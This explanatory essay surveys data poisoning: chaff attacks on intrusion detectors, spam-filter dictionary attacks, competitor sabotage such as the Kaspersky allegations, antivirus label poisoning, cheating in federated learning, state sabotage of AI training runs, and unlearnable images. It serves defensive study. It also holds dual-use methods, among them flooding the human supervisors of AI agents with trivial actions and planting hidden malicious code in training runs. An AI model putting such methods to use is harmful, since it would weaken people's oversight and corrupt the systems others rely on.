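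Huang and colleagues later reported on a filter trained on 1,000 messages. The defence again rejected every dictionary e-mail, but it also rejected some useful messages. With the defence, the filter recognised 87% of spam, up from 80%, but 95% of legitimate mail, down from 98%. The defence therefore more than doubled the errors on legitimate mail, causing on a smaller scale the kind of harm the attacker wanted.

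The other defence adjusts the cut-offs for "legitimate" and "spam". Poison raises the scores of legitimate mail but tends to raise those of spam too, so new cut-offs might still separate them. Nelson and colleagues trained a filter on half of the data and used the other half to choose the cut-offs. The filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam, and it labelled only a moderate amount "unsure". But it labelled almost all the spam "unsure", even when attack e-mails were just 1% of the messages. People who look through their "unsure" folder for real mail would see the spammer's advertisements, so the spammer would get much of the benefit of people turning the filter off, even if they left it on.

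### More alarms than anyone can read

An organisation may keep its intrusion detector running and still lose most of its protection. Suppose a detector checks a million events a day, ten of which are real attacks, and flags all ten. The organisation's analysts can read 1,500 alarms a day. If they have no way to tell which alarms matter most, then

chance of reading a given alarm = 1,500 ÷ number of alarms,

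or 100% if there are no more than 1,500.

| False positives among harmless events | Alarms per day | Alarms that are real attacks | Chance that analysts read the alarm for a given attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,010 | 1 in 101 | 100% |
| 0.3% | 3,010 | 1 in 301 | 50% |
| 2% | 20,010 | 1 in 2,001 | 7.5% |

At a false-positive rate of 2%, the detector still flags every attack, but the analysts read, on average, fewer than one of the ten real alarms each day. On about 46% of days, they read none. The detector classifies about 98% of events correctly, down from 99.9%, a drop that might not cause concern in a report on average accuracy. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, the alarm for an intruder would have an even chance of going unread.

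The analysts would do better if the detector ranked its alarms and the real attacks stayed near the top. They could also make the detector less sensitive until the number of alarms fell back to 1,500, but they would then miss any attack that scored below the new cut-off. The unread alarms stay in the records, so an investigator may find the intrusion later, after the damage is done.

Switching off the intrusion detector would be a mistake even at a 2% false positive rate, though Barreno and colleagues suggested that an attacker might force an administrator to do so. Without it, analysts who read 1,500 of the million events at random would have a 0.15% chance of seeing any given attack, so the poisoned detector is still about 50 times better than none. The calculation is different for a spam filter, because every false positive can make the user miss a real message.

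An attacker can also overload analysts without poisoning anything. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. One entry, *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, describes sending junk inputs to a working system so that analysts waste time on the detections. It extends the idea to AI agents, where an attacker could overwhelm human supervisors with trivial actions that need review. This is simpler than poisoning, but the attacker in the example would have to generate 19,000 suspicious events every day, and the analysts could block their source. After successful poisoning, honest users set off the false alarms, so the analysts have no source to block.

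Another entry, MITRE's *Erode AI Model Integrity*, covers a slower loss of trust, in which an organisation spends time and money trying to fix a degraded system and doing the system's work by hand. MITRE's *Erode Dataset Integrity* lists similar losses of time and money for people who have to correct a poisoned dataset. An attacker could aim only to cause these losses, without planning a second attack.

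### Teaching a detector that attacks are normal

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies an attacker who plans a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a victim with traffic, and needs to send that traffic across an internet provider's network without triggering the provider's detector. The detector learns what normal traffic looks like and retrains every week.

The detector works much like the low-rank filter described earlier. It uses principal component analysis to find the main patterns in the traffic, subtracts them from each new measurement, and raises an alarm if too much is left over.

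Before attacking, the attacker adds junk traffic, or chaff, in varying amounts along the same route. This makes traffic on that route vary more, so the detector turns one of its main patterns towards it. The later attack then looks like part of a normal pattern and leaves little over. If the attack has size 100 and lies at an angle θ to the normal patterns, the part left over is

100 × sin θ.

Suppose a detector learns which direction in the data is normal, ignores the part of any attack that lies along it, and raises an alarm if the remainder reaches 50 units. When a 100-unit attack is at 90 degrees to that direction, all 100 units remain and the detector catches it. If the attacker first adds chaff (junk data) to the training data and reduces the angle to 20 degrees, only 34 units remain and the detector misses the attack.

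Rubinstein and colleagues tested this on traffic records from Abilene, an American research network, simulating an attack on each of its 144 routes in every five-minute period of a week. They also simulated a slower "boiling frog" version, in which the attacker starts with a little chaff and adds more each week. Before each retraining, the provider removes everything the detector flags, but the chaff that gets through makes the next detector more tolerant.

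| Poisoning | Extra traffic | Attacks missed | Traffic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.67% | Real |
| One week, attacker sees one link | 10% | 28% | Real |
| One week, attacker sees the whole network and its future traffic | 10% | 38% | Real |
| Three weeks | Growing 5% a week | 50% | Simulated |
| Three weeks | Growing 15% a week | More than 70% | Simulated |

An attacker who saw only one link thus reduced the detection rate from about 96% to 72%. The detector still caught most attacks, and an attacker risks discovery with each retry. Reducing the detection rate to 50% within one week took about 18% more traffic.

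In the slow attacks, the detector usually rejected only about 5% of the chaff. When the chaff grew by 15% a week, the detector rejected much more at first, but its rejection rate fell to the same level after a month. Rubinstein and colleagues had to simulate the traffic for these tests because the real traffic changed too much for the detector to work consistently from one week to the next, even without an attacker. They argue that the attacks' success on steadier traffic is strong evidence, since the detector should work better on such traffic. But relying on simulated traffic also means that nobody has shown how well slow poisoning works on a real network whose traffic keeps changing.

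The poisoned detector also raised fewer false alarms, so an owner who judged it by the number of complaints would think it had improved. Changing its sensitivity wouldn't repair it, because with 20% chaff its scores separated attacks from normal traffic hardly better than chance.

### Defences against slow poisoning

Rubinstein and colleagues' defence replaces the measure of variation that the attacker exploits. Standard principal component analysis uses the standard deviation, which one extreme value can inflate. For example, the numbers 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a standard deviation of 1.6, and changing the 12 to 100 raises it to about 40. The new detector uses the median distance from the median, which is 1 in both cases. This detector performed almost as well as the old one on clean traffic and much better on poisoned traffic.

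Keeping old data also helps. Suppose a simpler detector accepts any measurement within a distance R of the average of its n training examples. A poisoned example at the very edge moves that average by R/(n + 1). As the dataset grows, each new example counts for less. If no clean data arrive in the meantime, moving the average by d times R takes about

n × (eᵈ − 1)

poisoned examples. Starting from 1,000 clean ones, the attacker needs about 1,700 to move the average by R and 147,000 to move it by 5R. If the detector instead gives every new example a fixed weight of 1/1,000 and gradually forgets the old ones, 5R takes only 5,000. Huang and colleagues report the same exponential growth from their earlier work, and add that a detector that never forgets adapts less and less to honest changes in the data. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* studies detectors of this kind and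 finds that an unconstrained attacker can poison them, but that suitable constraints put a strict upper limit on the damage.

Barreno and colleagues proposed a more direct check. After each retraining, the owner runs the detector on a special test set of known intrusions, variants of them, and random inputs that resemble them. A detector that has become too tolerant would miss more of these, even if its alarm count looked normal. The check works only if the test set includes something close to the later attack, which on a network with 144 routes means testing each route.

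### What spammers have done in practice

Bursztein, who worked on protecting Google's services from abuse, reported in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The post doesn't give the effect on Gmail's accuracy, so it is evidence of the spammers' intent but not of their success.

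In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) examined four months of user votes at a large webmail provider. Spammers were using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam, so the filter took longer to block the computers that sent it. The researchers' method for finding these accounts identified 1.1 million suspects, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%.

Both cases fit the precursor pattern, since the false votes taught the filter to let later spam through. But neither account describes an attempt to get legitimate mail marked as spam so that users would give up on the filter. The false votes may also have helped only particular senders or kinds of message, which would make them closer to a subpopulation attack than an indiscriminate one.

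Huang and colleagues had considered this kind of attack unrealistic for SpamBayes, because people in a small organisation have no reason to label spam as legitimate. They noted that webmail is different, since many of its users may be malicious. A spammer who can vote to mark spam as legitimate has little need to send a 90,000-word e-mail. They also observed that in most known attacks on spam filters, spammers disguised their messages rather than interfering with training.

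Bursztein recommends limiting each user's contribution, using a trusted test set, and running each new filter alongside the old one on the same traffic. These steps would catch a sudden, general loss of accuracy fairly easily, so spammers have another reason to prefer narrower changes.

### When is general damage worth causing?

An attacker who already knows the second attack can usually prepare for it better with targeted poisoning than with general damage. Rubinstein and colleagues studied an attacker who could add chaff anywhere on the network. In their approximate solution, the best plan was to put all of it on the links that the coming attack would use. Huang and colleagues therefore class this as a targeted attack, even though it weakens a detector that watches the whole network.

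General damage also warns the defender. An attacker who wants people to abandon a filter can't avoid this, because they have to notice that it is failing, so the attacker has to hope they turn it off instead of repairing it. A person with a filter on their own computer may well do so, but a security team is more likely to investigate and restore the previous model. The second attack then has to happen before the repair. In the alarm example, if the team takes five days to restore the detector, 50 attacks occur in that time and the analysts miss the alarms for about 46 of them, but an attacker who needs another month to prepare gains nothing.

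Users who turned the spam filter off may leave it off even after the model is repaired, because they have to decide to turn it on again. It is unknown whether they would leave it off long enough for a spammer to benefit.

General damage makes more sense when the attacker hasn't settled on the second attack. Suppose an attack has a 4% chance of getting past a healthy detector, 28% after general poisoning, and 70% after poisoning aimed at exactly that attack. The attacker will eventually use one of k equally likely methods but has to poison the data now. Preparing for one method gives an overall chance of

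4% + 66% ÷ k.

With two possible methods, this is 37%, so the attacker should pick one and prepare for it. With three, it is 26%, and general poisoning is slightly better. With ten, it is under 11%. The comparison assumes that both kinds of poisoning take the same amount of poison, but weakening a detector against everything probably takes more.

An attacker who knows little about a victim's mail, network or plans may also choose a general attack because they cannot target anything specific. In Nelson and colleagues' study, an attacker who wanted to block one message had to guess many of its words, but one using the dictionary attack only had to know what language the victim's mail was in.

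In a third case, many attackers share the benefit. When a user turns off a spam filter, every spammer can reach that user, not only the one who poisoned it, so each spammer would rather let somebody else pay for the attack. If poisoning a filter costs $20,000 and brings each of 50 spammers $1,000, together they gain $50,000, yet none of them would do it alone. The attack could still be profitable for a group that sends most of the spam, or for one that charges other spammers for access to the unprotected users.

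## Why would a competitor poison a rival's model?

A company could profit from damaging a rival's model if dissatisfied customers left the rival and bought its own product instead. A company with only one large rival also wouldn't have to share the gain with others, as the spammer who poisons a filter does. For the attack to pay, several things must be true at once:

- The rival trains on data that the attacker can influence.
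- The damage gets past the rival's own tests.
- Customers notice the damage and switch.
- The attacker keeps the poison out of its own model.
- The expected gain exceeds the cost of the attack and the expected penalties.

### Damage that customers see and the developer misses

Competitors can most easily reach a rival's training data when the rival collects it from the public or from other companies. Antivirus companies exchange suspicious files, and AI companies copy many of the same web pages. A bank that trains a fraud detector on its own customers' payments is much harder to reach, because a competitor would have to open accounts there and make fake payments.

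The rival's tests are a bigger obstacle, because a developer can usually detect much smaller changes than a customer can. Suppose poison raises a translation model's error rate from 5% to 6%. On 10,000 trusted test sentences, the developer would expect 600 mistakes instead of 500, a difference of more than four standard deviations. A customer who translates 50 sentences would expect 3 mistakes instead of 2.5. If a drop in general quality is large enough to drive customers away, the developer will probably catch it before release.

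A competitor's poisoning is harder to notice if it keeps the rival's model from improving rather than making it worse. Suppose a year of new data would have cut the rival's error rate from 5% to 3%, but poison in that data keeps it at 5%. The developer will see no decline when it compares the new model with the old one, and may conclude that the new data weren't very useful. If the attacker's own model has meanwhile reached 3%, customers who compare the products will see a difference. A competitor benefits because it only needs the rival to fall behind, while most other attackers would gain little.

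### General damage or one bad mistake?

A competitor would usually do better to cause one conspicuous mistake than to lower the model's overall accuracy. An antivirus product that disables a common printer program can anger many customers, yet its overall error rate hardly changes because the program is one file among millions. Such a targeted attack also needs less poisoned data.

General damage suits a competitor better when customers choose by overall scores, such as those in magazine rankings or on leaderboards. It also suits a competitor that can't predict which mistakes would matter to customers, or that wants to slow the rival's progress. The damage can also last longer, because the rival knows what to fix once customers complain about a printer program, but has few clues to the cause when its model is slightly worse at everything.

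In the research literature, the usual example of a dishonest competitor is the one from Cinà and colleagues described earlier, in which a company gets a rival's e-mail marked as spam. That attack is targeted, and it poisons a customer's filter, so the rival loses business but none of its own models are damaged.

### Would the attack pay?

A rough estimate is

expected profit = (chance of success × customers who leave × share the attacker wins × profit per customer) − cost − (chance of getting caught × penalty).

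Suppose a successful attack drives away 20,000 of a rival's million customers, each worth $100 to the company that wins them. The attack has a 20% chance of success and costs $100,000. There is a 2% chance that someone traces it to the attacker, who would then lose $10 million in penalties and business. If the attacker is the only alternative, it wins all 20,000 customers and the expected profit is

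$400,000 − $100,000 − $200,000 = $100,000.

If the customers instead spread evenly over five companies, the attacker wins only a fifth of them and expects to lose $220,000. Even with a single rival, doubling the chance of getting caught to 4% turns the expected $100,000 profit into a $100,000 loss. The attack is therefore most attractive when there are few competitors and little risk of getting caught.

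The estimate also assumes that the poison doesn't harm the attacker's own product. Poison on a public web page reaches everyone who copies the page, possibly including the attacker. A company could keep a list of its poisoned files and remove them from its own training data, but the list would be damning evidence if an employee leaked it. The list also wouldn't cover altered copies made by other people.

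Some customers might also give up on the whole category of product. A spam filter or virus scanner is worth paying for only if people trust it, and a scandal about one product can make them doubt the others.

The table compares four markets on the conditions that differ most.

| Market | Can a competitor reach the training data? | Would customers notice and switch? | Can the attacker avoid the poison? |
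|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus software | Yes, through shared samples | Yes, if the product blocks programs they use | Yes, if it checks files itself |
| Chatbots trained on web text | Partly, but developers filter the text | Yes, switching is easy | Only by tracking its own poison |
| A model that competitors train jointly | Yes, directly | It depends on their products | Yes, it knows what it sent |
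| Fraud detection in banks | Hardly | Rarely | Yes |

Antivirus software and joint training fit best, and antivirus software is also the subject of the best-known allegation.

### The Kaspersky allegations

In August 2015, Reuters' *Ex-Employees Say Antivirus Giant Faked Malware to Damage Rivals* reported claims by two anonymous former employees of Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company. They said the company had tricked competitors' products, including those of Microsoft, AVG and Avast, into treating harmless files as malicious. The campaign allegedly ran on and off for more than ten years and peaked between 2009 and 2013. According to the former employees, co-founder Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks to punish companies he thought were copying his software, and the company also wanted a larger market share.

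Such an attack would exploit the trust between antivirus companies, which share suspicious files directly and through VirusTotal, a Google service. Because so many new files arrive, companies use automated systems to produce signatures, patterns for recognising known malware. The former employees said that Kaspersky staff inserted bad code into copies of common programs and submitted the copies anonymously. If a competitor's system learned to recognise an altered copy, it might also flag the genuine program.

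This resembles the 2006 attack on automatically generated worm signatures, but it is targeted, because the attacker chooses which genuine program the competitor will block.

Kaspersky Lab had openly shown that antivirus companies relied on each other's verdicts. *On the way to better testing*, a post on its research blog Securelist, describes an experiment from around the start of 2010. Staff created 20 clean files, marked ten as malicious in their own product, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. Ten days later, up to 14 other companies flagged the ten marked files. The post blames cheap product tests that make a company look bad if it doesn't flag what others flag, but acknowledges that some of the false alarms probably had other causes.

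*Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), a post on a rival company's blog, WeLiveSecurity, called the experiment "a little suspect" and noted that several companies had flagged only one or two of the files. But researchers from both companies soon published a joint post, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, saying they agreed on all major points, including that copied false alarms can seriously bias product tests.

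Boris Sharov, head of the Russian antivirus company Dr.Web, described a similar test to KrebsOnSecurity (2015). Dr.Web sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were harmless. Seven products flagged them anyway, and a week later, half of the products did. Sharov still doubted that Kaspersky Lab, also a Russian antivirus company, had deliberately attacked anyone, and said that a company which analyses every file itself "will never be fooled like this".

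### What the other antivirus companies saw

Someone attacked Microsoft's antivirus system by submitting a batch of hundreds of altered clean files. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, by Jia and Batchelder of Microsoft (2013), reports that the files arrived on March 6 and caused the product to wrongly flag three harmless programs the next day, including an installer for a Brother printer. The mistake affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft corrected it within eight hours.

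The attacks continued. In the slides for their talk, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, the same researchers, Batchelder and Jia (2013), counted about 300 altered clean files between March 6 and April 12, and about 2,000 specially made junk files after that. The senders hid their identity with Tor, an anonymity network. Batchelder and Jia assumed the senders were looking for weaknesses. They searched three months of records for signs that someone had already used Microsoft's product as a weapon, and found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive.

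Other companies told Reuters similar stories. AVG's former technology chief described waves of bad samples about four times a year for four years, ending in early 2013. Avast found many altered network drivers, and its chief operating officer suspected skilled malware writers who "wanted to have some fun". Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the attack on the printer software. Batchelder had told his staff not to identify the culprit, because he cared more about fixing the weakness.

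Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running a secret campaign to cause false positives and said it had been a victim too. Eugene Kaspersky wrote in his blog post *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* (2015) that his company's products wrongly flagged the gaming service Steam and two other popular programs in November 2012, after someone had spent months submitting altered copies. At a private meeting in 2013, antivirus companies discussed whether another antivirus company was responsible or a powerful attacker was adjusting its malware to avoid detection, but they didn't reach a conclusion. Kaspersky Lab told Reuters in 2015 that it believed no antivirus company was behind the attacks, because such attacks would hurt the whole industry.

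Two weeks after the first story, Reuters described e-mails that Eugene Kaspersky had allegedly sent in 2009. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Kaspersky Threatened to 'Rub Out' Rival, E-mail Shows* quotes one about AVG: "More and more I get the desire to smack them with their falses". In another, he allegedly wrote that an earlier attack, in 2002 and 2003, had improved the company's position in China. An anonymous Chinese expert said that Kaspersky Lab had faked some of its own malware detections there so that a competitor who copied them would cause problems on customers' computers. Those customers then "came to Kaspersky", the expert said. The company replied that the e-mails might not be genuine. Even if they are genuine, they don't confirm that the company attacked AVG.

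The evidence is much better for some parts of the story than for others:

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Someone made antivirus products block harmless programs by submitting altered files | Separate accounts from several affected companies, including a technical one from Microsoft | Strong |
| A competitor was responsible | Anonymous former employees and disputed e-mails, against the company's denial | Weak |
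| The attacker gained customers | One anonymous expert and one disputed e-mail, both about China | Very weak |
| The attacks lowered a product's overall accuracy | None, since the known errors concerned particular programs | None |

No court or independent investigator appears to have publicly established that a company poisoned a competitor's model. Such attacks could still have happened without becoming public. A successful attack may look like an ordinary software fault, and a victim that discovers an attack has reasons to repair the damage without telling its customers.

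### What the law says

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage a protected computer without authorisation by knowingly transmitting information. "Damage" includes any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system, which describes poisoning fairly well. If the losses reach $5,000 within a year, a first offence can bring up to ten years in prison, and the victim can also sue. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised acts intended to impair a computer's operation or the reliability of its data, and carries the same maximum sentence.

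Both laws depend on authorisation, which is harder to judge when the victim invites the data. VirusTotal accepts files from anyone, and a scraper copies web pages that nobody sent to it. In its own statement, Kaspersky Lab called actions of the kind alleged "illegal", but it told Reuters that "their legality is at least questionable".

### Poisoning through antivirus labels

Developers of machine-learning malware detectors often collect training files from services such as VirusTotal and treat other companies' antivirus verdicts as correct labels. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, tested whether an attacker could exploit this. They made small changes to files that reversed the antivirus verdicts but barely changed how the files looked to a machine-learning detector. A detector trained on the altered files would then learn the wrong labels for the originals too.

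They describe two aims. "Evasion" means getting the detector to accept a particular piece of malware. "Defamation" means getting it to flag a particular harmless program, which hurts the program's developer and users. A software company could use defamation against a competitor without tampering with any model the competitor owns, much as in the story about spam.

Yang and colleagues chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets and trained eight detectors on labels from 13 antivirus engines. The attack could poison at most 0.06% of the training files for each target, or 60 files in a set of 100,000. On average, the poisoned detectors misclassified 92.08% of the targets. The strongest of six defences reduced the success rate only to 82.14%.

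The detectors otherwise worked normally, and their average F1 score on clean files fell by at most 0.15 percentage points. The attack is therefore targeted, and for a competitor it takes less effort and is harder to notice than lowering the model's overall accuracy.

These laboratory tests don't show that a competitor has done this. But when Yang and colleagues submitted altered harmless programs to the real VirusTotal, enough products flagged them to exceed the thresholds developers commonly use to label a file malicious. Evasion worked less completely there, though the altered malware did get far fewer malicious verdicts. Yang and colleagues treat this reduction only as a potential risk.

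### Sabotage from inside

An employee can damage a model without poisoning any data. In October 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model, but it didn't accuse a competitor.

Someone who can change the training code could make a model learn badly from good data, so filters that look for unusual examples wouldn't help. The company would need to review code changes and record who made them. An insider who slips bad examples into a dataset is poisoning data, but that attack still depends on a breach of trust inside the company. A competitor might find it easier to bribe an employee than to influence public data, but the employee could later testify against the competitor.

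### Competitors who train a model together

Federated learning can give a competitor a direct way to influence a rival's model. Two online shops might train a shared recommendation model because neither has enough data alone, even though each would like the other's recommendations to be worse. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) analyses this conflict as a game.

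In the simplest version, N companies want to estimate an average, such as how much a typical customer spends. Each company calculates the mean of its own sample and sends it to a server, which averages the messages and returns the result. A company can falsify its message by adding random noise or a bias. Its reward is

average squared error of the other companies' estimates − λ × its own squared error,

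where λ is a positive number that is larger for a company that cares more about its own accuracy.

A dishonest company needn't lose any accuracy, because it knows what noise it added and can subtract the effect from the server's average. Suppose ten companies each compute a mean from their own data, with an expected squared error of 1. If everyone is honest, the shared average has an expected squared error of 0.1. Now one company adds noise with a variance of 100. Averaging divides the noise by ten and its variance by 100, so the others' expected squared error rises by 1, to 1.1. They would have done better to rely on their own data, while the dishonest company still gets 0.1.

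The other companies can protect themselves by giving their own data more weight. In this example, the best weighting reduces their error to about 0.57, which is still almost six times what it would be if every company were honest. As long as they give the shared average any weight, the dishonest company gains by adding more noise. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone, and Dorner and colleagues proved that this game therefore has none with a finite amount of falsification.

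### A payment rule that restores honesty

Their solution is to fine each company in proportion to the squared distance between its message and the average message, and to share each fine equally among the other companies. If C is the size of the fine per unit of squared distance, honesty is an equilibrium when

C > 1 ÷ ((N − 1)² − 1).

With ten companies, C must be more than 1/80 for a company to lose by cheating. In the example, the noise moves the dishonest company's message away from the average by nine tenths of the noise, which raises its expected fine by 81C. The noise also moves the average away from the other companies' messages, so they pay slightly more in fines, of which the dishonest company receives an extra C. Its net cost is therefore 80C, which must be greater than its gain of 1, the increase in the others' error.

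When everyone is honest, the expected payments cancel out. The rule can't work with only two companies, because their messages are always equally far from the average and the fines cancel out even if one cheats. It also requires companies to value money and accuracy on a common scale. A company whose customers really are unusual could pay fines for honest messages.

Dorner and colleagues also proposed a version without money, in which the server returns a noisier average to companies whose messages look suspicious. They later found a gap in the proof while using a language model to translate the paper's results into the proof checker Lean. Noise in the average doesn't hurt a company that ignores it, so such a company can send extremely noisy messages without penalty. This version works only if every company cares at least a little about improving its own estimate.

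For models trained over many rounds, they proved that large enough fines can keep the added noise as small as desired, but only under conditions that exclude most neural networks. They then tested the fines on a neural network learning to recognise handwritten characters. Each writer was a participant, and a third of them added noise. Without fines, these writers benefited from adding noise because it raised the shared model's loss, by 0.042 at the highest noise level they reported. A small fine made that much noise unprofitable. Even with a fine four times as large, 90% of honest writers paid less than 0.006 on average.

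The dishonest participants in this study add noise to their updates, which is not quite data poisoning. But Dorner and colleagues point out that moderate noise has much the same effect as leaving out a random part of one's data. A company might therefore weaken its rivals by contributing less data than it promised, which is harder to prove and easier to excuse than sending false data. The study shows that competitors would have a reason to cheat if their rewards took this form, but it doesn't measure how often real companies cheat.

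### Sabotage between states

States that compete over AI have a similar motive, but they are concerned with security rather than customers. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If one great power tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in nearly every field), its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes the proposal's methods, which range from "covert operations that degrade training runs" to physical damage. Corrupting the training data is one way to degrade a training run, so the proposal could include poisoning, though it doesn't depend on it.

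Indiscriminate poisoning would suit a state that mainly wants to delay a rival, since the state doesn't need the rival's model to make any particular mistake. But it is poorly suited to deterrence. Poisoned data work only if the rival doesn't find them, and a threat the rival knew about, as it must to be deterred, would encourage it to inspect its data.

A false claim of sabotage might be useful, however. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, suggests that China could make the United States afraid to use its own models for military purposes by hiding malicious code in American training runs, or merely by claiming to have done so. Such sabotage would be closer to a backdoor than to a general loss of accuracy.

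Critics doubt that the wider plan would work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the basic threat "just isn't credible". AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* objects that states may not be able to see their rivals' progress. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better surveillance could make covert sabotage less and less feasible. If AI projects also became resistant to cyberattacks, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

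Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that powerful states are unlikely to stand by while a rival gains an insurmountable advantage. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage rivals anyway, and that the right measures could turn this temptation into stable deterrence.

Delaney puts the chance that such threats or attacks will slow AI development by at least six months at about 25%. This is the product of three rough estimates: a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, a 60% chance that it then attacks American AI projects, and a 60% chance that the United States backs down. The 25% covers everything from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes, so the chance that data poisoning causes such a delay must be lower.

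Delaney also points out that people who favour MAIM have a reason to oppose the strongest cybersecurity for AI projects. If cyberattacks can still succeed, a worried state is less likely to resort to missiles. But weaker security would also make it easier for criminals and commercial competitors to get at the training data.

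## Can a company spoil its own data so that a rival who copies it gains little?

A social network may want people to look at the photographs on its site but not want competitors to train models on them. It could poison the photographs by changing each one so slightly before publishing it that people hardly notice, and keep the originals for training its own models. A competitor that scrapes the site gets a large training set that looks normal, but a model trained on it does badly on ordinary photographs. Researchers call such images unlearnable data.

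Here the owner of the data is the poisoner, and whoever copies the data is the victim. Discovery matters much less to the owner than to other poisoners, because a competitor that tests its model, sees the damage and deletes the images has still gained nothing by copying them. The plan fails if the competitor can repair the images.

### A small change to every example

The owner faces a variant of the two-level problem described earlier:

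choose δ₁, …, δₙ to maximise L(V, w\*),

where w\* minimises the average loss on (x₁ + δ₁, y₁), …, (xₙ + δₙ, yₙ), and no value in any δᵢ is larger than b in size.

Each xᵢ is an original image, yᵢ is its correct label, and δᵢ is the change to its pixels. V is again a set of clean validation examples. The limit b keeps the images usable for people. Researchers often set it at 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to full brightness.

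An attacker who adds a few examples to someone else's dataset can make them extreme, but they have to outweigh all the clean examples. An owner who poisons its own dataset can change each image only slightly, but may leave a competitor with no clean examples, which makes the poisoning budget ε (the ratio of poisoned to clean examples) infinite.

Poison that works when all the training data is poisoned can do little when only a small part is. Lu and colleagues tested this with error-minimising noise, a method for making data unlearnable that is explained below. A ResNet-18 trained only on CIFAR-10 images with this noise was right 19.93% of the time, down from 94.95%. When they instead added a few such images to the clean data, at a budget of 3%, accuracy fell by only 0.19 points, compared with 5.54 points for their generator attack.

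### Pushing a competitor's training in the wrong direction

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data*, wrote for companies that publish data but also depend on them for an advantage over competitors. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network on the original images.
2. Calculate the gradient of a reversed loss, which penalises the network for recognising the originals correctly. This is the target gradient.
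3. Adjust the pixels of the published images, within the limit b, until ordinary training on them produces a gradient that points the same way as the target.
4. Repeat from several random starting points and keep the best result.

The third step minimises

1 − (g(target) · g(altered)) ÷ (|g(target)| × |g(altered)|),

which is 0 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. A competitor who trains on the altered images should then be unlearning the originals without knowing it.

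Fowl and colleagues tested this by training new networks from scratch on the altered images. The table shows the networks' accuracy on clean images. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs, and the task is to identify the person.

| Data | Unaltered | Changes up to 8/255 | Changes up to 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.70% | 37.58% | 27.49% |
| CIFAR-10, training procedure known to the owner | 93.16% | 36.83% | not reported |
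| CIFAR-10, unfamiliar training procedure | 93.16% | 55.34% | 43.14% |
| CelebA | 91.02% | 85.54% | 61.53% |

Random noise of the same size as the smaller changes lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only to 90.52%, so the damage came from the design of the changes. But the competitor's model still learns something, since its 37.58% accuracy on ImageNet is far above the 0.1% that guessing among 1,000 classes would give. On faces, the smaller changes lowered accuracy by less than six points. Fowl and colleagues argue that even a drop of a few points can preserve a commercial advantage.

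A social network can't wait to collect all its photographs before altering them, because users constantly upload new ones. Fowl and colleagues therefore designed the changes for each image separately, using a network trained on only 10% of the data. The competitor's accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell to 36.42%, so the method doesn't require a complete dataset. Making the changes harder to see weakened the protection more. With one penalty for visible changes, the competitor's accuracy rose from about 45% to 70%.

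### Noise that a model learns as a shortcut

In *Unlearnable Examples* (2021), Huang, Ma and colleagues made the images easier to classify, which seems like the opposite approach. They trained a surrogate model for a few steps, adjusted the noise on each image to lower the surrogate's loss, and repeated both steps until the surrogate classified nearly all the altered images correctly. They call the result error-minimising noise.

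This works because a model learns mainly from examples it gets wrong. With the standard loss for classifiers, an example pushes up the score of its correct class in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that class. The push is therefore 500 times weaker when p is 99.9% than when it is 50% (0.001 versus 0.5). Once the noise makes the model sure that a picture shows a frog, the model learns almost nothing about frogs from that picture. New photographs don't contain the noise, so the model has learned little that helps it classify them.

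It may seem surprising that a model can rely on changes that people can't see. Suppose the owner gives every class its own random pattern of plus and minus signs, one for each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, and moves each value by 8/255 in that direction. A model can detect the pattern by adding up all the values with the same signs. The noise changes this sum by

3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 96.

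Across unaltered photographs, the sum would typically vary by only about 14. The pattern is faint at every pixel but very clear across the whole image, and it is much easier to learn than the shape of a frog.

Huang, Ma and colleagues tested both a single noise pattern added to every image in a class and separate noise for each image. On CIFAR-10, the shared patterns lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.95% to 16.42%, and the separate noise lowered it to about 20%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the shared patterns lowered accuracy from 76.52% to 2.70%. The shared patterns are easier to discover, however, because averaging many images from a class can reveal them.

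Random patterns also lowered accuracy eventually, but the network learned real features first, so a competitor could get a useful model by stopping after about 15 passes through the data. Error-minimising noise kept accuracy low throughout training.

### What if the competitor has other data?

These results assume that the competitor trains only on protected images. *Beyond Full Poisoning* says that existing methods commonly assume this. The assumption is hard to satisfy, since a company that copies one website probably copies others too.

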